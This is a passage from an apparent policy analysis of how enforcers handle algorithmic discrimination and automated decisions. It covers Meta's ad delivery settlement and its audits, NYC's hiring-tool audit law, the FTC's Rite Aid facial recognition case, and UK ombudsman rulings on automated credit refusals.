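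The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts and obtained a settlement that changed the company's algorithm. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) examined job adverts and found sex discrimination. Both European offices handle discrimination complaints, but like a classic ombudsman, neither can compel Meta to do anything.

### How a neutral advert gets a lopsided audience

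Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an advert, its software holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that an advert's total value is its bid multiplied by the estimated action rate (the chance that the user will click, or do whatever else the advertiser wants), plus a score for the advert's quality. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta bid for them. They see neither the individual bids nor the predictions.

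Suppose, with invented figures, that a garage is hiring a mechanic and Meta bids $2 a click on its behalf. The software predicts a 1.5% chance that Tom will click and a 0.5% chance that Anna will. With a quality score of one cent, the advert is worth four cents when the user is Tom and two when it is Anna. If the best rival is a shoe advert worth three cents for either of them, Tom sees the job and Anna sees the shoes. The software can produce this result without data on Anna's sex if people who behave like her online have seldom clicked on such adverts. Because the auction shows only the winning advert, a modest difference in predicted clicks can decide whether a user sees the job at all.

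For shoes, nobody minds this. For jobs, it means that a trained mechanic can miss a vacancy because of what other women clicked on.

Competition between advertisers could be a more innocent cause of lopsided audiences. If shops bid heavily for women's attention, a garage with a small budget will reach mostly men, whatever the software predicts about mechanics. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) separated the two explanations by buying several adverts at once, all aimed at the same people. Adverts for lumberjack and taxi-driving jobs therefore competed with the same advertisers for the same users. Their audiences should have been similar if the content made no difference, but they differed. The audit also ran housing adverts with different wording and pictures. Some went to audiences that were more than 72% Black, about the same as a plain advert linking to Google, while others went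 to audiences only 51% Black. The housing adverts' audiences differed little by sex.

### From a housing complaint to a settlement

In August 2018 an assistant secretary at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed the complaint that began the American case, so no home-seeker had to notice any of this first. HUD charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019. Meta chose to have a federal court hear the charge, and the two sides then negotiated for three years. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department filed its lawsuit and the settlement together. It was the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to its announcement, *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*.

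Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and denied all wrongdoing. The penalty was the most the law allowed, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, though it was small for a company of Meta's size. The agreement gave nothing to people who had missed adverts, and it is hard to see how anyone could have identified them.

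Meta also had to stop offering housing advertisers its Special Ad Audience tool, which looked for people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Meta had introduced it under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, as a fairer version of an older tool. Imana and colleagues cite an audit that found the replacement still biased. The 2019 settlement had mostly limited what advertisers could choose, while the new one addressed how Meta's own software then delivered the ads.

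Meta's main promise in the agreement was to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) that would bring the audience for each housing advert closer to the people eligible to see it. The two sides had until the end of 2022 to agree on numerical targets, or the agreement would lapse and the government could resume litigation. They reached agreement nine days late. The threat of renewed litigation probably weighed more with Meta than the penalty did, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected.

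### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta built the system for housing adverts in the United States and chose to apply it to job and credit adverts too, so the mechanic's job can serve as an example. Suppose half of the garage's audience are women, but Facebook shows the advert to women only 300 of the first 1,000 times.

1. The garage labels the advert as a job advert, which switches the system on. Meta also checks for unlabelled adverts of these kinds and refuses to run them.
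2. Meta sets a baseline. It takes a sample of users who fit the garage's criteria and saw any advert in the past 30 days, and works out what share of all those adverts women saw. Here the share is 50%. Heavy users count for more than occasional ones.
3. Meta counts who has seen the garage's advert so far. It takes sex from people's profiles, estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to protect privacy. Women have 30%.
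4. Meta calculates the variance by adding up the gap for each group and halving the total. Women are 20 points short and men 20 points over, so the variance is 20%. A fifth of the showings would have to move from men to women to match the baseline.
5. A machine-learning module raises or lowers the bid for each user. The module receives no one's sex or race. It gets a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, and predicts which adjustment will narrow the gap.

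Meta repeats the last three steps while the advert runs. If the module multiplies the bid for Anna by two and a half, the job advert is worth three and a half cents and beats the shoe advert. Because the variance covers every showing so far, an early imbalance fades slowly. If the next 1,000 showings split evenly, women will have had 40% of the total and the variance will still be 10%.

The module could also narrow the gap by halving the bid for Tom. The job would then be worth two and a half cents, and he too would see the shoes instead. Lawyers and computer scientists call this levelling down, and nothing in the settlement prevents it.

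### Targets, results and an outside test

A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set targets for the share of housing adverts that had to stay within a variance of 10% and the share that had to stay within 5%. These targets rose in three stages during 2023. A housing advert with a variance of 20%, the same as the mechanic advert's, would have exceeded both limits. The table gives the targets for adverts with more than 1,000 showings. Slightly lower targets applied to the count of all adverts with at least 300 showings.

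| Share of housing adverts with | Target, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report by the consulting firm, which was the outside reviewer. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated every figure and got exactly the same results as Meta. It also ran Meta's method on artificial data and noted six quirks, such as samples that were sometimes too small, but concluded that none could have changed the outcome.

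Exact agreement is weak evidence that Meta's figures were accurate, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse placed no adverts of its own, so it could check Meta's arithmetic but had little means of checking the underlying counts.

Imana and colleagues placed six adverts that had nothing to do with housing, including one for a hair product that they expected to reach mostly Black women and one for golf that they expected to reach mostly white men. They ran two copies of each advert for a day, on a budget of $20 a copy, and labelled one copy as housing to switch the system on. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter roll, in lists of 30,000 people split evenly by race and sex. They did this three times for race and three times for sex, for a total of 36 pairs.

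Without the housing label, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With the label, it was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was mostly small even without the label. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it by averaging the labelled adverts, which weakens the test because they were partly comparing those adverts with themselves. But the hair and golf adverts should have drawn opposite audiences, and with the label both were close to that average, which suggests the system had an effect.

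Alongside this improvement, a labelled advert reached about 10% fewer people than its twin on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. In four of the six tests of the hair advert, the labelled copy reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. The researchers also tried splitting the advert's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so the lower reach and higher cost of labelled adverts were at least partly due to how the system was designed.

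Part of the problem is the settlement's wording. Its targets count showings rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. They also count every advert equally, regardless of how often it is shown. The settlement allows up to 19% of adverts to exceed the 10% limit for race. If Meta chose the largest ones, these could account for nearly 79% of all showings, an estimate based on how unevenly showings are distributed among political adverts on Facebook. Nobody has shown that Meta did this, but the reviewer's calculations would not have revealed it.

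The most useful result for comparing binding and voluntary remedies came from a smaller test with the hair advert. With a housing label, the advert reached an audience that was 43–44% Black, compared with 60–65% without a label. With a job or credit label, which should also have switched the system on, the figure was 55–60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta said it ran the same system for all three categories, but the system made a large difference for housing, where a court could enforce a numerical target, and a small one for jobs and credit, where Meta had volunteered to use it. The test covered one advert and three audiences, and it measured race, not sex. Still, Meta never published targets for jobs or credit, so it could run a weaker version there without breaking any promise that outsiders could check.

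### After June 2026

The settlement and the court's power to enforce it lasted four years, until 27 June 2026. There is no public sign that either side asked for an extension. The agreement no longer requires Meta to run the system on housing adverts. Meta may well have kept it, but an outsider could find out only by repeating the experiment. The agreement called for a reviewer's report every four months, but the Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists none after the fifth.

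An extension would have been surprising. *Discrimination cases unravel as Trump scraps core civil rights tenet* (Mark and Meckler, 2025) describes how the administration began dismissing cases and undoing settlements that relied on disparate impact, the principle that a neutral policy can discriminate through its effects. Judges ended consent orders with five lenders early at the Justice Department's request, according to National Mortgage News' *DOJ quietly axes more redlining settlements with lenders*. At HUD, where the Facebook case had started, lawyers filed a whistleblower complaint showing that the department had closed or halted at least 115 fair housing cases, Human Rights Watch reports.

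HUD charged Facebook during Trump's first term, and the government dropped this kind of enforcement during his second. An enforcer that answers to ministers or a president can stop pursuing a harm that continues. The settlement also released the government's older claims, so a future administration would have to build a new case on what Meta has done since June 2022.

### The Dutch and French findings

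In Europe, campaigners did the work that HUD had done in the United States. Global Witness, a campaigning organisation based in England, placed job adverts in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, and found similar biases in all six. Facebook showed the adverts for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. The experiments led to four complaints by the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes, according to the American broadcaster KVIA. A woman who missed a mechanic's job could not have made these complaints on her own, because only the buyer of an advert can see who received it.

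The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly on the basis of sex, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral rule or system puts one group at a disadvantage. The institute found that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and told the company to revise it. European equality law puts the burden of proof on the accused party once facts suggest discrimination. The institute's reasoning matters for AI cases generally because the complainants could win with an experiment from outside, without having to explain how the algorithm worked.

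The Défenseur des droits reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, in a case brought by Global Witness, the Fondation des Femmes and the women engineers' group Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). The Défenseur gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures (Kumararajah, *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*). Meta rejected the decision in a statement less than four weeks later (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

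There is no public sign that Meta has changed how it delivers job adverts in either country, or that a court or another regulator has acted on either finding. In some European countries, Meta does stop advertisers from freely selecting the audience for a job advert by age, sex or postcode, according to the version of its rules tracked by ConductAtlas. The Americans tried this kind of remedy in 2019, but it does not address a lopsided audience when the advertiser has selected everyone.

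The two European offices therefore have an official finding of discrimination but no remedy, while the Justice Department obtained a remedy without an admission from the company. The American process took almost four and a half years from HUD's complaint to a working system, but it produced a change in housing adverts that independent researchers could measure. I give that more weight than the lack of an admission.

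A finding can still help someone who goes to court. The Amsterdam judge in the Grok case ordered daily penalty payments five weeks after the foundation Offlimits filed its claim, and Bureau Clara Wichmann might be able to use the same Dutch rule to sue on behalf of women it cannot name. Bureau Clara Wichmann would also have an official ruling, which Offlimits lacked. Its case would be harder in one respect, because Meta disputes that its system discriminates, whereas X and xAI agreed that undressing people without consent was wrong.

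The judge would also have to decide what a fair audience for a job advert is, and the American settlement is the obvious model to improve on. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes minimum standards that would close most of the gaps that Imana and colleagues found. They would require platforms to count the people an advert reaches, apply the rules to large campaigns as well as small ones, avoid levelling down, and give independent auditors enough data to check the results.

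## New York City's hiring law and Rite Aid's facial recognition: how enforcers learn of harm

Global Witness could study Facebook's job adverts from outside because anyone can buy an advert and see who receives it. Software that sorts job applications is harder to test from outside, so in 2021 New York City passed a law requiring employers to have it tested and publish the results. The city's consumer agency can fine employers that don't, but it has mostly waited for complaints. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition after journalists exposed the practice.

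### Who has to do what in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, sorts or recommends job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Employers and employment agencies may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias in the past year and they have posted a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that they will use the tool and what it will assess. The tool's vendor has no duties under the law, although it often holds the data an auditor needs.

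The auditor's main calculation is each group's "impact ratio", the share of its applicants the tool selected divided by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. In the city's example, a tool selects 52.2% of white men and 42.0% of Black men, so the ratio for Black men is 0.81. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

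Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the department passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

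The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It would have no figures for the age group of Ruth, the invented 58-year-old applicant whom a council's software marked down for a six-year career gap. The figures for women might show some effect of career gaps, but the many women without gaps would dilute it.

The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. It can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each missing notice counts as a separate violation. The fines go to the city, not to applicants.

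### Complaining about a notice that never came

DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, details of the job, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected breach. Applicants would normally learn about the tool from the notice, so those best placed to complain are people whose employer gave notice but broke another requirement, such as publishing the audit. Applicants whose employer ignored the law completely have little to put on the form.

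Even an applicant who finds out about the software cannot tell whether the law covers it, because that depends on how the employer's recruiters use the scores. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

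In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, they found audits from 14 and notices from 12. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not have seen notices sent only to applicants.

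These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have had no such tool, some may have decided the law did not apply to them, and others may have withheld an audit they should have published. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered its questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, a claim outsiders could not check.

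Employers had good reason to reach that conclusion. The fine for one unlawful tool is $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year by the study's calculation, while a published audit with poor ratios could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the students found, only nine were below 0.8. This may be because most tools are fair or because employers kept bad results private, and the published figures don't show which.

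In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found them for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, and the rules exclude applicants from the calculation when these details are unknown. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.8. If it also rejected 20 women who had left the question blank, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data and found that many tools with acceptable published results could be below 0.8.

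### The Comptroller's test calls

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the system ineffective. DCWP had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its intake process was picking them up, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

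The auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

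Misrouted calls are only part of the explanation. Even if three in four genuine complaints had also been misrouted, the true total would be only about four times the recorded one, which is still very small for a city with millions of workers. Most people affected probably never tried to complain, because they did not know they had anything to complain about.

DCWP checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data they used and how employers had published the results. Nobody has ruled on these possible breaches, but the auditors' count is more credible because DCWP had not followed its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

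The way DCWP chose companies was a bigger weakness than the number it reviewed. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers that had published audits, and DCWP chose from those lists. An employer that published nothing was therefore less likely to be reviewed than one that had tried to comply but published a flawed audit. The auditors also searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the FTC for other companies that might be using these tools.

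Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive investigations and that the department rarely conducted them. DCWP replied that it relied on complaints because it was short of resources, which suggests that the auditors were right about the law.

DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better records, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. It declined to study why so few people complained, set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or investigate all the breaches the auditors had identified. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This reasoning is circular, because a department that looks mainly at complaints will not find much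 evidence of breaches that nobody complains about.

### A former federal enforcer takes over

Sam Levine, appointed by Mayor Zohran Mamdani, became DCWP's commissioner in January 2026. He had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it brought the Rite Aid case. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, had advised the mayor's transition, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department asks.

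Most of the new measures protect customers. A proposed rule would require businesses to say when they use a customer service chatbot and to offer a human instead (Sundaram (2026), *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The POWER Act, which the mayor announced in October, would let New Yorkers sue companies over unfair practices (NYC Mayor's Office (2026), *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue*). Non-profits such as tenants' unions could sue too, according to a statement by a campaign group that supports the bill (Hagen-Smith (2026), *Economic Liberties Applauds Mayor Mamdani’s Power Act*). Letting groups sue would help with harms that individuals cannot see, as Offlimits showed with Grok. But the city's main consumer law covers the sale, lease or loan of goods and services, and job applicants aren't buying anything, so it is unclear how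 much the bill would help people like Ruth.

The clearest step on hiring tools is the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. A study could tell the department which employers use these tools, which it has never known. Levine has also said that the city will concentrate on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 is one of them. The department's refusal to look for breaches beyond complaints predates Levine's appointment, and reversing it would probably achieve more than higher fines. The department could begin by asking the city's largest employers which tools they use and how much weight recruiters give the scores.

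### Rite Aid's false matches

In July 2020 Reuters reported that Rite Aid had put facial recognition cameras in about 200 shops over eight years, and the company said it had switched them off. The FTC filed its case almost three and a half years later, on 19 December 2023. Its complaint describes a system meant to catch shoplifters, in which staff added tens of thousands of people to a database of suspects, often using poor pictures from security cameras or phones. When the software matched a shopper's face to one of these pictures, it alerted employees in the shop.

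The software produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, it sent more than 900 alerts from over 130 shops about a single person in the database. Employees followed shoppers, searched them, accused them in front of friends or family, told them to leave or called the police. In one shop, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The Commission said false matches were more likely in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

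Unlike a rejected job applicant, a shopper whom staff had searched for no reason knew that something had gone wrong. But Rite Aid did not tell customers about the cameras, and it discouraged employees from mentioning them. Customers could complain about a rude or racist employee without suspecting the software, and it took reporters to connect the incidents to one system. Rite Aid also did not measure how often its matches were wrong, so it had no figure that might have prompted it to report itself, as the Finnish police did over Clearview.

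To settle the case, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It had to delete the images it had collected, along with any models or other products built from them, and tell the companies it had shared them with to do the same. If it used a similar system again, it would have to tell people when it added them to a database or acted on a match, and answer their complaints in writing. The notice requirement addresses the problem in New York, because it gives the people affected the information they need to complain.

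The wrongly accused customers received no money. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency could not win refunds through its main route to court. The FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 data security order, which can bring a fine. But Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before the settlement, so a large fine would have come at the expense of its other creditors. Deleting the images may also have destroyed the best evidence of which people the system had flagged, if any of them wanted to sue.

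### Deleting a model

The FTC had ordered companies to delete algorithms before. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data it had harvested and any "algorithms or equations" derived from that data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, the older remedy of making a wrongdoer hand over its profits.

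The argument for deleting the model is that a company that only pays a fine or deletes the original data keeps the model it broke the law to build. Deleting the model removes that benefit without requiring the enforcer to identify victims or put a price on the harm, which suits cases like Clearview's.

An order to delete a large model would be drastic if only a few of the millions of sources it learned from were unlawful. If companies cannot yet remove only what a model learned from those sources, as OpenAI's answers to the Canadian offices suggest, an enforcer may often choose to leave the model alone. Outsiders would also find it hard to check that a company has deleted every copy.

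The remedy fitted the Rite Aid case better, because the images and the data derived from them made the system dangerous. But the order covered only what Rite Aid and its suppliers had built from those images. Other shops could keep using a supplier's general face-matching software if it had been trained on other pictures. The false matches also came from poor photographs and a lack of testing, and another retailer could repeat those mistakes.

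### How long an order lasts

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last shops that October, about three years before the ban was due to end. The case can still affect other retailers, which can read the complaint as a list of precautions to take.

The FTC also changed. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners. In July the administration used its AI plan to tell the Commission to review its earlier orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened innovation in AI. In December the Commission set aside its order against Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant. It had alleged in its 2024 complaint that Rytr's tool could produce detailed customer reviews with little connection to anything the user had typed in. The order, which was in force for about a year, had banned the company from offering such a service. The Commission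 now said the complaint had not justified the order.

A change of commissioners was enough to reverse the Rytr case, without any new evidence about the product. The case was arguably weak, since a writing tool has many honest uses and the Commission had not shown how many fake reviews people had posted. The Rite Aid settlement was slightly better protected because it required a federal court's approval. That protection is limited too, since the lenders' consent orders ended early and Facebook's housing remedy expired.

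The FTC has continued to bring cases about AI. In 2025 it settled with Workado, whose tool for detecting AI-written text was far less accurate than advertised, and sued Air AI over claims about how much its customers could earn. It also demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots, including their effects on children. Both cases concerned a seller's promises to its customers, which an enforcer can compare with the results. Rite Aid's shoppers had bought no AI product and heard no promises about one. For people in their position, or for rejected job applicants, the FTC's change of priorities matters more than the number of cases it brings.

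### Problems that a change of government would not solve

*Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), published by Georgetown University's law school in July, argues that American enforcement was weak even before these reversals. The first reason it gives is money, since agencies with small budgets avoid complex cases and settle early. It also says that most agencies have no clear power to demand the technical data that would show how a company's system works. An agency that cannot prove its case also gets weaker settlements, because it has little to bargain with.

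A company under an FTC order usually sets up a privacy programme and pays for audits, while the product that caused the harm stays much the same. Many settlements let a company avoid admitting wrongdoing, and executives rarely face charges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, went further in May 2026 by dropping a rule that stopped companies from denying the accusations after they had settled. There are exceptions, and Cohen and colleagues mention the FTC's $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019 and its $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon in September 2025. The Amazon settlement also shows that the current administration is willing to act against a large technology company in some cases.

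Their point about single enforcers bears most directly on how long a remedy lasts. When one agency has nearly sole responsibility for a kind of harm, companies become effectively immune if it stops acting. They say the second Trump administration essentially dismantled the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervised lenders. Texas, by contrast, did not depend on any federal agency when it won $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 under its own facial recognition law.

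They therefore want several agencies and states to have overlapping powers. They also want agencies to explain publicly why they dropped a case and to lose the discretion to settle the worst violations cheaply. Companies would have to document how they turned their policies into computer code. Agencies would get an explicit power to order the redesign of a product, much as safety regulators can order a carmaker to fix a defect. The company would propose its own solution first, and the agency could take the product off the market if it found no proposal acceptable. This power would give agencies an option between deleting a model and leaving it alone. It would have suited the hiring tools in New York, where the law can require a test but not a correction.

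The paper is a set of proposals backed by examples, and it does not measure how often enforcement fails. Its proposals are mainly meant to deter companies, so they offer less to people already harmed. Adding enforcers could make it harder for those people to get help. New York's helpline sent callers about a single law to the wrong offices three times out of four, and if five agencies shared the job, a person harmed by an AI system could more easily complain to the wrong one. The risk is smaller if the agencies pass complaints to each other or look for harm themselves. Levine's move from Washington to New York shows both the strength and the limit of having several enforcers, since the city can now pursue cases that the federal government may not want, but only for people who live, work or shop there.

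## The UK Financial Ombudsman Service and proposals for an AI ombudsman

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, a hybrid body that advocates of an AI ombudsman often cite as a model, can make a bank, insurer or lender pay the customer who complained. The people harmed received no money from New York's fines or the FTC's case against Rite Aid.

### From complaint to binding decision

The customer complains to the firm first, and the firm normally has eight weeks to answer. A customer who is still unhappy can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose *How we resolve complaints* sets out the next steps.

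1. An investigator reads what both sides have sent, usually without a hearing, and proposes an outcome. Most cases end here because both sides accept it.
2. If either side objects, an ombudsman looks at the whole case afresh. An ombudsman who expects to disagree with the investigator usually sends out a provisional decision and invites comments.
3. The ombudsman issues a final decision. If the customer accepts it by a set date, the firm must obey. If the customer rejects it or does not reply, it binds nobody, and the customer may still be able to sue.

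Neither side can appeal an ombudsman's decision, and judicial review usually covers only whether the decision was rational and the process fair. An ombudsman can award up to £455,000, or £205,000 if the firm's conduct dates from before April 2019, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman can recommend more, but the firm may refuse to pay the excess.

Firms pay the Service an annual levy and a fee for each case. The fee is £650 after a firm's first three complaints, and firms pay it even when they win, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). A bank facing a £200 complaint therefore has a reason to settle early, whatever it thinks of the merits. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) puts the Service's average cost per case that year at £1,174, which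 is more than the fee.

The Service received 214,600 complaints that year, down from 305,700 the year before, and upheld 30% of those it resolved (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, 2026). Between April and June 2026 it received another 53,600 and upheld 26%, or 30% excluding complaints about car loan commission (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). It closed about half of that quarter's cases within three months of starting to investigate. "Upheld" means only that the customer got a better outcome than the firm had offered, which can be much less than the customer wanted.

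### Mr O's mortgage

*DRN-5826587*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision, concerns a complaint against NatWest by a customer it calls Mr O. He took out a mortgage of about £240,000 with the bank in 2023. In November 2024 he asked to borrow £45,000 more, mostly to pay off credit cards whose interest-free periods had ended. He failed the bank's automated credit scoring. NatWest told him that this ended his application and that he could try again in three to six months, but it did not tell him why he had failed. He borrowed the money elsewhere, which he said cost him more than £13,000 extra, and he wanted NatWest to cover that cost.

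The investigator rejected Mr O's complaint, but the ombudsman upheld part of it. She accepted that a bank may keep its scoring criteria from customers because they would interest competitors. But she expected NatWest to show the Service why the software had refused Mr O, and the bank replied that it had no information about this. Nobody at NatWest had reconsidered the application by hand, although data protection guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office suggested that Mr O had a right to ask for that.

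She then considered what would have happened if NatWest had handled the application properly. Mr O wanted to increase his mortgage by almost 20% within two years of taking it out, and his card debt had more than doubled. She concluded that a human underwriter would probably have refused him too. On that reasoning, NatWest had not caused the £13,000 cost, so she awarded only £500 for the distress of a refusal that nobody could explain. Mr O asked for £5,000 as a compromise, without success.

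The ombudsman could find against the bank without understanding the software because, as in the Dutch ruling on Facebook's job adverts, the firm's failure to justify the result was enough. Recovering a financial loss was harder, because the customer needed to show that a proper decision would have gone his way. The bank's reasons would have been the best evidence of this, but they were missing, so the ombudsman had to work from the customer's application notes. A customer whom the software had refused by mistake would lack the same evidence.

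The award also left NatWest's scoring unchanged. The decision does not require the bank to record reasons or to offer other rejected applicants a manual review. NatWest paid £500 and, presumably, the £650 fee, which is a small cost for a large bank if few customers complain.

### Similar refusals, different answers

Other ombudsmen have treated similar refusals differently. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6102878* (2026), Bank of Scotland's online checker showed a customer as ineligible to apply for a loan, and the bank would not explain why, even to the ombudsman. The ombudsman upheld the complaint and awarded £100. When the bank objected that it had won a nearly identical case, he replied that the Service does not operate on precedent.

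HSBC did better in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5705998*. It had refused a £20,000 loan and given "credit scoring" as the reason. The ombudsman held that this met the bank's obligations and did not mention having seen what the score was based on. HSBC might have had a good answer if she had asked it the question her colleagues put to NatWest and Bank of Scotland, but the customer can't know that.

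Banks have more freedom with fraud checks. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5630628*, NatWest's software had blocked a customer's payment for two CDs he had found on social media. The ombudsman accepted that staff might be unable to explain a block based on data from many thousands of transactions, and agreed that detailed explanations could help fraudsters. This is reasonable for a small purchase, but a customer whose payments the software repeatedly blocks would need a better answer.

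A more basic problem with chatbot complaints is that there may be no record of the conversation. A Santander customer who did not have his card tried to get the card number from the bank's chatbot, then called its automated phone line and gave up after three and a half minutes. Santander had no recording of the call, because it starts recording only when a person answers, and no transcript of the chat, because it keeps transcripts only for customers who have logged in. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5841033*, the ombudsman believed the customer's account but rejected the complaint because he could have found the number in the bank's app.

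These are a handful of decisions, and the published database excludes complaints that end with the investigator. The Service's chief operating officer, Harris (2026), says in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that complaints about firms' use of AI "remain low", although many customers now use AI to write their complaints. The number may be low partly because customers don't see AI as the problem. Mr O, for example, complained about a refusal without an explanation, and would have had the same complaint if a human had made the decision.

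### Twelve million car loans

HSBC's customer also asked the ombudsman to consider how automated lending affects customers in general. The ombudsman replied that the Service can look only at individual complaints, and that wider effects are a matter for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms.

Another rejected applicant had already tried the FCA. After the Service rejected a complaint about a bank's credit card "bots", this person complained that the regulator was letting banks use technology unfit for the purpose. The FCA replied that its rules allow automated scoring and that its complaints scheme does not cover complaints about its rules. It passed the details to its supervisors. The Complaints Commissioner (2024), who reviews how the FCA handles complaints about itself, checked the confidential response and was satisfied that the regulator had considered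 the information, but could not tell the complainant anything more. If the supervisors did find a fault in the bank's system, the person who reported it would probably never hear. (Approved consumer groups can bring a super-complaint, which the FCA has to answer publicly.)

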